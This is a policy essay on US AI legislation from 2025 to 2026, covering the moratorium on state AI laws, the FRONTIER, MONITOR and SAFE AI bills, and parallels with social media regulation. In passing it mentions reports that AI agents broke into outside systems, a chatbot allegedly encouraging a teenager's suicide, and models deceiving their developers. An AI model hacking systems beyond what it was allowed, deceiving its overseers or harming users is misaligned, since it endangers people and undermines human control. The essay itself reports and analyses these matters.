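That last advantage is smaller when one state is very large. Critics of California argue that companies often apply its rules everywhere, because running a separate product for one state costs more than complying. In that case a poor Californian law burdens people in Ohio, who cannot vote out the legislators who wrote it. Nobody can compare states with and without the rule either, because companies follow it in all of them. This is the best argument for federal control of frontier developers, who mostly train one model for the whole country. The House clause treated all AI uses it covered alike, although the argument is much weaker for school software and tenant screening,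 where a state's rules can affect only that state.

Frazier and Thierer also argued that states could keep learning through general laws. Instead of passing a law against AI-driven discrimination in lending, a state could strengthen its discrimination rules for all automated decision systems that lenders use. But this route was narrow, because automated decision systems were one of the three things the House had put off limits. A state would probably have had to apply the same requirements to systems outside that definition as well. Some harms can be handled that way, but a general law could not require developers to report that an AI model has deceived them, because no ordinary product does anything similar.

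### What decided the vote

Timing arguments were prominent in the debate, but they explain less of the result than their prominence suggests. Blackburn accepted a five-year moratorium on 29 June and rejected it a day later, though its length had not changed. She objected to the exemptions. Hendrix (2025), in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*, quotes her statement that the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most" and could let large technology companies go on exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives".

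Parents whose children had died after harm online asked Congress to drop the moratorium. One was Megan Garcia, who was suing the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. Nashville's music industry wanted to keep the ELVIS Act. The conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon called Blackburn and urged her to strike the moratorium, which he saw as a threat to states' rights. Arkansas Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders led 17 Republican governors against it, and 40 state attorneys general also opposed it. Governors and attorneys general would defend their powers against Congress in almost any field, regardless of how fast the technology was changing.

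Blackburn's one argument about time concerned the order of events. She said Congress could not block state laws "until" it had passed federal laws on children's online safety and privacy to replace them. This view does not require believing that AI will soon be too entrenched to regulate. It also left her free to support preemption later, and many other senators were free to do the same. Cantwell herself said after the vote that the Senate could now work on a federal framework.

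The vote is therefore weak evidence that senators accepted the early-window argument. It better supports the view that Congress would not take powers from the states without offering something in exchange, and later proposals also support that view.

### Attempts to revive the ban

The Trump administration returned to the idea within weeks. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed withholding some broadband money from states with "burdensome" AI laws. In November, House Republican leaders turned to another must-pass bill, the annual defence authorisation act. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reports that Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, was circulating new language to ban enforcement of state AI laws. Trump backed the effort the next day, calling for "one Federal Standard" and warning that China would otherwise catch up.

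Opponents repeated most of their earlier arguments and added that the ban had nothing to do with defence. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called the ban "a poison pill". The defence act that Congress passed in December covered how the military and intelligence agencies use AI, but did not restrict state AI laws.

Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of their federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration had to rely on lawsuits and the threat of withholding funds. Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote that the president had no authority to "eliminate"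 state laws or ban states from regulating AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Unlike the executive order, the House moratorium would have lasted for a fixed period, which AEI and others valued because companies could plan around it. An executive order lasts until a president withdraws it or a court blocks it, and lawsuits take an unpredictable time to resolve. Companies still had to comply with state laws while they waited, so the order gave them neither uniform rules nor a date when they would get them.

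In March 2026 the White House asked Congress, in a legislative framework, for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which a federal regulatory scheme would preempt a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the commission had no power to preempt state law.

### From ten years to three

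On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the 2025 moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the most serious attempt at a federal bargain, a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still regulate how people deploy and use AI.

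In return, the draft offered federal rules requiring large developers to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents, and submit to outside audits, with fines of up to $1 million a day. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes this as "federalizing" the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier models, which state attorneys general would help to enforce.

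Placed side by side, the proposals changed in more than length.

| Proposal | Length | State laws affected | What Congress offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, May 2025 | 10 years | Nearly all AI-specific restrictions | No federal safety rules |
| Senate version, June 2025 | 10 years | The same, in states that took the money | A share of $500 million |
| Blackburn–Cruz, June 2025 | 5 years | The same, with conditional exemptions | A share of $500 million |
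| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | 3 years | Laws on developing models | Federal transparency, audits and incident reports |

The cut from ten years to five looks like bargaining. Cruz needed Blackburn's support, so he offered her a moratorium half as long, along with the exemptions. Five years would still have been too long to address Amodei's objection, since he forecast fundamental change within two years.

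Trahan's office said the three-year limit would force Congress "to remain engaged" by making members review court decisions and changes in the technology. The 2025 expiry date marked the end of a pause on state rules, while the one in the 2026 draft was meant to make Congress revise its own law, which is closer to what Collingridge would have recommended. The sponsors also wrote in a joint article, quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), that AI policy could be "built to last" only if both parties wrote it. That is consistent with an expiry date if they meant that the federal safety rules should last while the restriction on the states came up for review.

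Obernolte also needed Democratic support and had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Trahan said the announcement of Mythos had persuaded her that a federal bill was worth it. She had good reason to want a short ban, because she faced advertisements in her own state against "a ban on state AI legislation."

Opponents were not satisfied with three years. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". He said the draft would turn the existing floor for state laws into a federal ceiling, just as the technology was moving fastest.

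Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, gives the more detailed criticism, and he is a useful critic because he thought the rest of the draft contained the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed. The 2025 moratorium, in contrast, would have replaced state laws with "essentially nothing", he writes. But he thought the draft would do more harm than good as written, mainly because it would block laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029. He expected AI's risks to become harder to deny in those years, which would let states pass laws that had been politically impossible in 2026, so even a short freeze could do serious harm if it covered that period.

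Bullock also doubted that the ban was as narrow as it looked. Trahan's office named only one California law, on training data, and part of another, on watermarks, that would disappear without a federal replacement. Bullock thought courts would consider what a state law did in practice. He cited a Supreme Court case on California's ban on selling certain meat. The Court held that the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law forbade states to do. By the same reasoning, a state law requiring chatbot companies to protect children might count as regulating development if the companies could comply only by retraining their models. He expected the draft to override Colorado's new law on automated decisions and a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material.

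His last worry was that Congress would lock in a framework designed for 2026 "indefinitely", though he doesn't explain how a three-year ban would become indefinite. Most likely, Congress, after struggling to agree once, would extend the limit on the states instead of writing something better. This is a fair concern given how often Congress has extended such limits, but the draft at least required a vote for an extension.

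### The position in December 2026

The sponsors responded to criticism of the bill's breadth when they formally introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act, limiting preemption to three subjects on which the bill itself set rules: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists laws protecting minors among those that states could keep, and mentions no expiry date for the preemption. The time limit had been most valuable when the ban was broad and nobody could tell what it might block. A lasting ban does less damage if it covers only what federal law already regulates, although states still could not strengthen rules on those three subjects if the federal ones proved too weak.

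Trahan dealt with that problem in November by revising her bill to propose "floor preemption", which would override state laws weaker than the federal one but keep more protective ones. Obernolte, who had wanted a national standard from the start, is not formally a sponsor of this version. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that none of the three main frontier bills before Congress on 4 December would override stronger state laws. They call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

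A federal floor would let states respond to new dangers without waiting for Congress, which would remove the fear that dominated the 2025 debate. But it would give the moratorium's supporters little of what they wanted, because companies could still face stricter rules in any number of states. Courts or a federal official would also have to decide whether a state law was more protective than the federal one if, for example, it demanded faster incident reports but weaker audits. As of early December, Congress had passed neither a floor nor a ban, and the executive order remained the main federal measure against state AI laws. Democrats will take control of the House in January.

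## Was social media a failure of timing?

Congress passed laws for the internet in 1996 and 1998, years before the large platforms existed, and companies still operate under them. Yet both sides of the debate over early AI legislation describe the early internet as having little law. Senators cited Congress's record on social media in 2023 to argue for acting early, and Cantwell later cited it to oppose the moratorium on state AI laws. Free-market opponents of early rules praise Congress for leaving the internet alone.

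People explain the weak regulation of social media in three ways, each of which leads to different advice about AI. Some think the companies had grown too powerful by the time legislators acted. Others blame early laws that locked in the wrong rules. A third group thinks constitutional limits, political deadlock and disputed science would have hindered regulation at any time.

### Companies too entrenched to control

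Facebook began in 2004, YouTube in 2005 and Instagram in 2010. By May 2023, Carlton and Neikrie thought social media had become "largely beyond accountability". They pointed to several bipartisan bills on privacy, transparency and children's safety, and complained that regulation often did not follow even when the public supported it.

The platforms' business model gives them a strong reason to resist regulation. Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, report that Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, testified that the company had consistently put profit ahead of safety. He said it concentrated on how often and how long people used its products because it makes no money from people who "step away". A daily time limit for teenagers would have cost Facebook very little in its early years,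 but it now threatens part of Meta's revenue, which was $201 billion in 2025.

The Kids Online Safety Act seems to fit this explanation. It would have required platforms to take care to prevent certain harms to minors. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024, in a package with new privacy rules, but the House let it lapse without a vote. Technology companies had lobbied against the bill, but House leaders also said it might lead to censorship, so its failure does not prove that the companies had become too strong to regulate.

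Competition is another source of entrenchment. If only one platform limits teenagers' use, it may lose them to its rivals, so voluntary restraint is unlikely. A law that applied to every platform would remove that risk, whether it passed early or late.

### Two early laws that lasted

Section 230 is part of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Its central rule is that nobody may treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a false accusation against a neighbour, the neighbour can sue the user but generally not the platform, even if the platform knew about the post. Another clause protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith.

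Congress was responding to a 1995 New York court ruling that held the online service Prodigy responsible for a user's post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. The ruling made a company that ignored its boards legally safer than one that policed them. Congress fixed this for message boards, and the same protection later covered companies with billions of users and software that chooses what each user sees.

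Changing Section 230 has proved difficult. In 2018 Congress withdrew its protection for some claims about sex trafficking, but broader bills to narrow or repeal the law stalled. Many Democrats want platforms to remove more harmful material and many Republicans want them to remove less, so they agree more readily that the law is wrong than on what should replace it. In December 2023 Hawley asked the Senate to pass his and Blumenthal's bill denying the protection to AI by unanimous consent, but Ted Cruz objected. Earlier that year the Supreme Court heard a case on whether Section 230 covers a platform's recommendations, but decided it without answering that question.

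The other early law is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, or COPPA. It requires a service to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from a child under 13 if the service is aimed at children or actually knows that the user is under 13. This gave general-purpose platforms a reason to avoid learning which users were children. They barred children under 13 in their terms of service and asked new users for a date of birth. In their later suit against Meta, the states alleged that it broke the law by relying on these self-reported ages instead of more rigorous checks (Smalley, 2026, *Meta pledges to overhaul kids' safety protections, pay $17 billion*).

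COPPA also shows that one part of a law can stay fixed while another adapts. The Federal Trade Commission writes the detailed rules, and in 2013 it extended them to photographs, location data and the identifiers advertisers use to track people across websites. In 2025 it added biometric data. But Congress put the age limit and the knowledge test in the statute, so the commission cannot change them. The Senate's 2024 package would have extended protection to teenagers under 17, but it did not pass the House.

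These laws explain a good deal about how American platforms developed, but less about why later control was weak, because an early liability shield does not have to rule out stricter regulation later. The EU gave online services a similar, though more conditional, shield in 2000 and kept it when it imposed heavy new duties on platforms in 2022. American states eventually got around Section 230 by suing companies over the design of their products and their statements about them, rather than over what users had posted, as Fortune (2026) explains.

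### Obstacles at any date

Congress tried early to protect children online, but the courts stopped it. The Communications Decency Act made it a crime to expose minors to indecent material on the internet. The Supreme Court struck that part down in 1997, partly because most websites had no workable way to check a visitor's age. Congress passed a narrower law in 1998, and courts blocked it before it could take effect. That was six years before Facebook launched, so it is hard to call this a failure to act in time.

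State legislatures met similar trouble three decades later. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan) lists several recent cases. A court blocked a Virginia law that would have set a one-hour daily limit on certain apps for minors. Another suspended a Utah law setting standards for age checks while the trade group NetChoice challenged it. The federal appeals court for California stopped the state from making platforms hide the number of "likes" from minors. *The First Amendment Problems With Meta's $17 Billion Deal* (Kosseff, 2026) reports that the judges held this was "not the least restrictive way" to protect children's mental health. Kosseff adds that in 2024 the Supreme Court recognised a platform's choices about the content it carries as protected expression.

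These limits are not fixed, however. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) describes the results of challenges to state design rules as mixed, with many cases pending. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. Age-checking technology had improved a great deal since 1997, so waiting made this rule easier to defend.

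The political deadlock is also only partly partisan. In 2022 a House committee approved a national privacy bill by 53 votes to 2. The bill never reached the floor, and one obstacle was Speaker Nancy Pelosi's concern that it would weaken California's privacy law. Congress had waited so long that California had passed its own law, which the state's supporters then wanted to protect. This is evidence that delay can make a national law harder to pass, although this obstacle was a state law rather than the power of the companies.

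The evidence that social media harms young people is also still disputed. Harvard Gazette's *Will Meta settlement reduce physical, mental health risks for young users?* (2026) quotes the scholar Christian Sandvig as saying there is "a consensus that the platforms are causing harm", but Gettysburg Connection's *Two verdicts in two days* calls the science linking platform design to mental harm contested. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in December 2023 that published research did not show that social media changed adolescents' health at the population level, though it accepted that the platforms could harm some of them. In 2019 the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed three large surveys and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in adolescents' well-being.

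Surveys like these cannot easily show whether social media makes teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers use more of it, and an average can hide severe harm to a minority. The US Surgeon General examined much of the same research in 2023 and warned that nobody could yet conclude that social media was safe enough for children. He and the sceptics disagreed partly about the data and partly about who should bear the burden of proof.

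The evidence that most influenced governments came from inside the companies. Ortutay and Chan trace the states' investigation of Meta to newspaper reports in 2021 that the company knew Instagram could harm teenagers, especially girls. According to EPIC, the states later relied heavily on internal research and messages that they obtained through the courts. Legislators had none of this evidence in 2012, but an early duty to disclose such research might have revealed it sooner. That possibility supports early transparency rules more than early limits on the product.

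### Late control in Europe and Australia

The EU's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, tests the claim that nobody could regulate the platforms once they had grown. Services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce the risks their systems create, submit to independent audits and give qualified researchers access to data. The European Commission can fine them up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover.

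Enforcement has been uneven. In April 2024 the Commission opened a case against TikTok over a newly launched app that rewarded people for watching videos. Less than four months later, in August, TikTok agreed to withdraw the rewards from the EU permanently. The Commission's case against X took two years to produce the first fine under the law, €120 million in December 2025, for faults that included misleading blue check marks and poor access to data for researchers. Much as Collingridge would have predicted, changing a new feature was much quicker than disciplining an established platform, though the Commission eventually did both.

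Australia chose a blunter rule. Since December 2025, large platforms have had to take reasonable steps to keep anyone under 16 from holding an account. The country's online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed children aged 10 to 15 around the start of the rule and again in March and April 2026. EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* gives the main results:

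| Share of children surveyed | November–December 2025 | March–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | not given | 81.5% |

Account holding had fallen by about a fifth. The figure for use understates the rule's effect, because children may still watch some material without an account. Even so, four in ten had an account that the platforms were supposed to prevent. The News International's *Most Australian teens still active on social media despite ban* (2026) attributes this to weak age checks. *Australia's teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a separate study found 85 per cent of Australians aged 12 to 15 were still using social media six months into the ban, and that the government wanted tougher enforcement. Ministers also defended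 the rule by comparing it with minimum drinking ages, which some teenagers get round too, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online*.

Almost every child in the survey is younger than Instagram and had barely started using it, so these numbers may not show that habits had become too strong to change. The platforms were still entrenched, because the children's friends and the things they wanted to watch were already there. A similar rule in 2010 would have met weaker habits, but the tools for checking ages were much cruder then, and experience with COPPA suggests that many children would have lied about their age.

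### The American trials of 2026

In the United States, courts held Meta accountable when Congress had not. On 24 March 2026 a New Mexico jury returned a $375 million verdict against the company. The state had asked for $2 billion, according to Reason (2026). Associated Press' *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026) reports that in August a judge in the same case ordered Meta to pay $567 million, mostly for treatment services for young people.

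The day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. A judge refused to overturn the $6 million award, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*, and Meta appealed in July. In May, Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube settled the first school district case due for trial, brought by Breathitt County in Kentucky. Claims Journal (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that similar suits could in theory expose the companies to almost $400 billion in liability.

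The largest case came from twenty-nine states, which had sued Meta in 2023 under their consumer protection laws and COPPA. A judge had let much of the consumer protection case proceed, as the order published by FindLaw shows. Before the trial she also ruled that, if COPPA applied to Meta, the company had not met its requirements for notice and parental consent, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). So COPPA, a 1998 law that had looked obsolete, still had some force.

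On 26 August, in the second week of the trial, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to $17.1 billion over ten years. It admitted no wrongdoing. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion. Meta also agreed to change its products for teenagers:

- a limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, which parents can lift for a while
- no access from midnight to 6 a.m. by default, apart from direct messages
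- no notifications during school hours
- hidden "like" counts by default, and a ban on filters that imitate cosmetic surgery
- stronger age checks, with maximum error rates
- the option of a feed that does not use personal data to choose what to show.

An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance with the settlement, and the courts can enforce or modify its terms. That makes the settlement easier to correct than most statutes, though it covers only one company. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, notes that Meta is withholding about $5.3 billion until Google and TikTok adopt some of the same measures and also contribute money. He calls the settlement "a 10-year experiment" because its obligations expire after ten years.

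Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat, a policy adviser at New York University, told Jackson that the feed option was a "major missed opportunity", because few users change default settings. The payment, about three months of Meta's profit, will not ruin the company. Still, turning off features that critics had complained about for years was commercially expensive but not technically difficult, even for a platform with billions of users.

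Kosseff argues that the states used the threat of penalties, which Meta had warned might reach $1.4 trillion, to obtain limits on speech through the settlement that they could not have enacted. If he is right, the constitutional obstacle remains, and a company willing to keep litigating might keep the features that Meta gave up. Jackson reports a contrary view from Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who says that a settlement is consensual and largely closes the constitutional questions.

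Late control was therefore possible in all three places, but it was slow. Anyone who joined Instagram at 13 in its first year was about 29 when Meta settled. The company could still change its product, but the remedy came too late for people harmed in the meantime. Most of the damage from delay was this harm to users, and less of it came from the companies' growing power than Carlton and Neikrie suggest.

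### What follows for AI

If entrenchment explains the record, legislators should regulate AI before its developers become richer and more people depend on them. Of the three explanations, only this one supports acting now without qualification. But events since 2022 have weakened it more than the other two, at least in its strong form, which holds that late control fails.

If early laws did the damage, an early AI law should be judged by what it contains. Section 230 protected companies, so its example counts as much against giving AI developers immunity or a long exemption from state law as against imposing hasty duties on them. COPPA did impose early duties, and the parts that only Congress could update aged worst. A frontier law with a fixed compute threshold would risk becoming outdated in the same way.

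People who blame the failure of social media regulation on the courts, politics and weak evidence have less reason to care when AI laws pass. They would want laws that survive a First Amendment challenge and produce better evidence. A duty to protect a model from theft restricts speech much less than a rule about what teenagers may see, so some frontier AI rules should fare better in court than social media laws have. Rules on what chatbots may tell children will probably face many of the same objections.

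The comparison between social media and AI has limits. Facebook started as a student's website, and no legislator in 2004 could have known which of many small sites would matter. Carlton and Neikrie observe that only major firms can make the upfront investment needed to train a frontier model. Regulators can therefore identify the developers before release, which makes early rules more practical for AI than they were for social media. But several of these developers are the same companies that social media and search made rich. They were already strong enough to resist a law when they began building frontier models, so a legislature gains less by acting early than the analogy implies.

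The legal starting point differs too. A chatbot composes its own answers, so courts may conclude that Section 230 does not cover them. If they do, people harmed by AI could sue much earlier than people harmed by social media could.

The methods that finally worked against Meta also depended on conditions that don't hold for some AI systems. Meta could change its product centrally, while a developer cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. The harm from Meta's product also built up slowly, so the states had years to collect documents and find injured users, and could still do something about the harm afterward. States could reasonably expect the same with a chatbot that encourages self-harm, but if a model helped someone release a pathogen, a lawsuit could only begin after the deaths.

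## Has delay made AI legislation harder to pass?

In July 2023 Amy Klobuchar feared that bipartisan agreement on AI in the Senate would decay if the Senate did not act soon. Three years later she was negotiating an AI bill with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Ted Cruz, who had led the campaign for the moratorium on state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account of the talks. Developers would have a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of some models, though companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The senators had published no text by mid-September, and Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess. Still, the talks suggest that the policy window had not closed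 permanently.

Congress passed little AI legislation in those three years. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025), a law firm's list of bills, listed one enacted law in December 2025, the TAKE IT DOWN Act on intimate images. Opinion in Washington, however, changed direction twice. In 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley proposed licensing developers, and OpenAI supported the idea. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how, by 2025, the federal government was more worried about overregulation and was actively opposing state rules. At the end of 2026 a senator again proposed requiring developers to get government approval, this time in a finished bill.

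### Lobbyists and campaign money

If delay lets an industry grow strong enough to block legislation, its lobbying should grow over time. Public Citizen, a consumer group that favours regulation, counted more than 3,400 federal lobbyists working on AI in 2023, twice as many as in 2022. Its count for 2025 was 3,570, or 26 per cent of all federal lobbyists, according to Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026).

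Most of the growth therefore seems to have come in 2023, when Congress first talked seriously about regulation. The comparison is rough, because Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) used a slightly different method from the earlier count. In the group's newer figures, the number of lobbyists grew by nearly 170 per cent in three years, which implies about 1,300 in 2022. The older figures imply about 1,700. If the newer method gives lower totals in every year, the number may have risen by about a third between 2023 and 2025, which is still much slower than the doubling in 2023.

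These totals include anyone who reported lobbying on AI, data centres or self-driving vehicles even once. According to Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI*, software and services companies employed only 30 per cent of the lobbyists, and the rest worked for industries such as health care, finance, manufacturing and defence. This pattern is consistent with Collingridge's account, in which businesses that use a technology acquire an interest in the rules for it. But a hospital chain that lobbies on AI may want stricter duties for the developers who supply it, so the totals do not measure opposition to a frontier law.

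Lobbying spending rose again in 2026. In the first half of the year, OpenAI nearly doubled its federal lobbying to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its to $3.53 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting. Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in previous years, roughly $6.5 million and $5 million. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*), slightly more than OpenAI and Anthropic together had spent in six months. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the government watchdog POGO, links that quarter's rise to bipartisan criticism and the prospect of regulation. As in 2023, companies spent more when a law looked more likely, so the spending is partly a sign that the window for legislation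 was open.

Campaign money was new, and there was far more of it. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts donations from AI developers, executives and investors at more than $180 million before the 2026 midterm elections. The money went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, and to groups that do not name their donors. In 2024, the cryptocurrency industry had likewise built a large fund to reward friendly candidates and punish hostile ones.

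But the AI industry was divided. One network, Leading the Future, wanted light regulation and a national law that would override state laws. Its donors included the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Another network, Public First, had significant support from Anthropic and wanted stronger safeguards. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional races.

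Their largest fight was over Alex Bores, the co-sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic congressional primary in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was unlikely to deter other legislators from regulating AI. After that race the networks became cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analysed federal election records and found that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

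In November, Leading the Future's affiliates lost their biggest competitive race, a Senate seat in South Carolina on which they had spent $4.8 million. The network had started with around $100 million and finished with just over $20 million. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Election results may understate the money's influence, because the threat of a hostile campaign can make a legislator quietly drop a bill. But part of the industry was funding the other side, and judging by the election results, the industry's spending had not protected it from regulation.

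### Investment and China

Republican leaders gave two reasons for holding back that could become more persuasive as AI grows. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress should "not smother American innovation". The next day, in a post quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), President Trump called AI and data centres the "Greatest Economic Development Engine in History" and dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax. He also wrote that China's president had promised to do nothing to stand in AI's way. But China has had rules for generative AI since 2023.

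The more the economy depends on building data centres, the more politicians risk by supporting a law that might slow construction. Public Citizen found that the number of data centre lobbyists had grown by 500 per cent in three years. But construction has also created opponents. On the day of the midterms, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Entrenchment is usually expected to happen unnoticed, through habits and supply chains, but data centres are hard to overlook. People who object to them may have no view on how developers should test their models, but will probably not punish a legislator for regulating AI companies.

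Rivalry with China has not clearly become a greater obstacle to AI legislation over time. The 2023 Blumenthal–Hawley framework already included international competition as one of its five pillars, alongside licensing.

### What bills lost before signature

State legislation is better evidence because some states passed laws. The sponsors of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both agreed to much smaller fines in their bills before the governors signed them, and companies that had lobbied for weaker bills largely got them.

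Bills lose provisions in any year, though, so this does not show that delay was the cause. A requirement for independent audits passed California's legislature in SB 1047 in 2024, but Newsom vetoed the bill, and legislators dropped audits from SB 53 in 2025. In 2026 Illinois enacted Senate Bill 315. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (Office of Sen. Scott Wiener, 2026) describes it as the first law in the country to require third-party safety auditors. Illinois may be more willing than California to regulate technology companies, as its early law on biometric data suggests. Still, opponents of audits were losing ground by 2026, when they should have been gaining it if delay had steadily favoured them.

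### Public concern and the alarm of 2026

Public opinion does not explain why the mood changed. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited.

| When Pew asked | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 38% |
| Summer 2023 | 52% |
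| August 2024 | 51% |
| June 2025 | 50% |

In Pew's surveys, public concern about AI jumped after the release of ChatGPT and then stayed level for two years. During those years Congress let the 2023 proposals lapse, and the House voted to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. Public concern was evidently not enough to get a law passed. But it also didn't fade during the delay, as it might have if the chance to legislate depended on a passing scare. Late in 2026 a poll for the news site Transformer, which Hashim and colleagues mention, found that voters wanted the next president to support an AI slowdown. Wanting a slowdown goes further than being concerned, but the surveys used different questions, so this result can't extend Pew's series.

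Events changed more than opinion did. After Anthropic announced Mythos in April, two House members took their federal frontier bill from discussion draft to introduction in seven weeks, which *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls fast for Congress on any subject. In September, shortly after reports that AI agents had broken into outside systems, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their products might threaten human existence. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that these incidents had "removed lingering doubts" and asked for a vote on their bill to evaluate advanced AI systems.

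Even John Kennedy, who thought in 2023 that senators weren't ready to write an AI law, had a bill of his own by 2026. *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists it alongside Hawley's bill and Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence.

None of the three had a date for a vote. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found on 17 September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. Johnson sent members home for six weeks without taking up AI. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only measure Congress could plausibly have passed before the elections was a "relatively toothless" one on the electricity costs of AI. Anger about data centres may well lead to more laws about electricity bills before any about catastrophic risk.

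Solender points out that Congress now legislates across party lines mainly after crises. After the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, it passed large bills on infrastructure, semiconductors and gun safety. If AI follows this pattern, Congress can still legislate after a delay, but it will tend to act after something has gone wrong, which advocates of early legislation wanted to avoid.

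### The bills of autumn 2026

By early December, Congress had three serious frontier AI bills, none of which had become law. Lori Trahan revised her FRONTIER Act in November. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

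Anthropic had also been circulating its own draft, which Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) describes the draft and the reaction to it.

| | Who would evaluate models | How the government could stop one | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | Block a dangerous model, without binding federal safety standards | Remain |
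| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Refuse the approval that every advanced model would need before release | Remain |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government staff inside the companies | Block an unacceptably dangerous model, or halt one in an emergency | Remain |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who would need no licence | Prove to a court that catastrophe was imminent | Some would fall |

Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills in Congress. It would require models to meet government safety standards and make developers liable when their models took unintended actions that affected third parties. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grew and to keep a set level of human oversight. In practice, the Center could stop a company from fully automating its AI research. No federal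 or state law discussed so far goes nearly that far, and neither did the 2023 framework.

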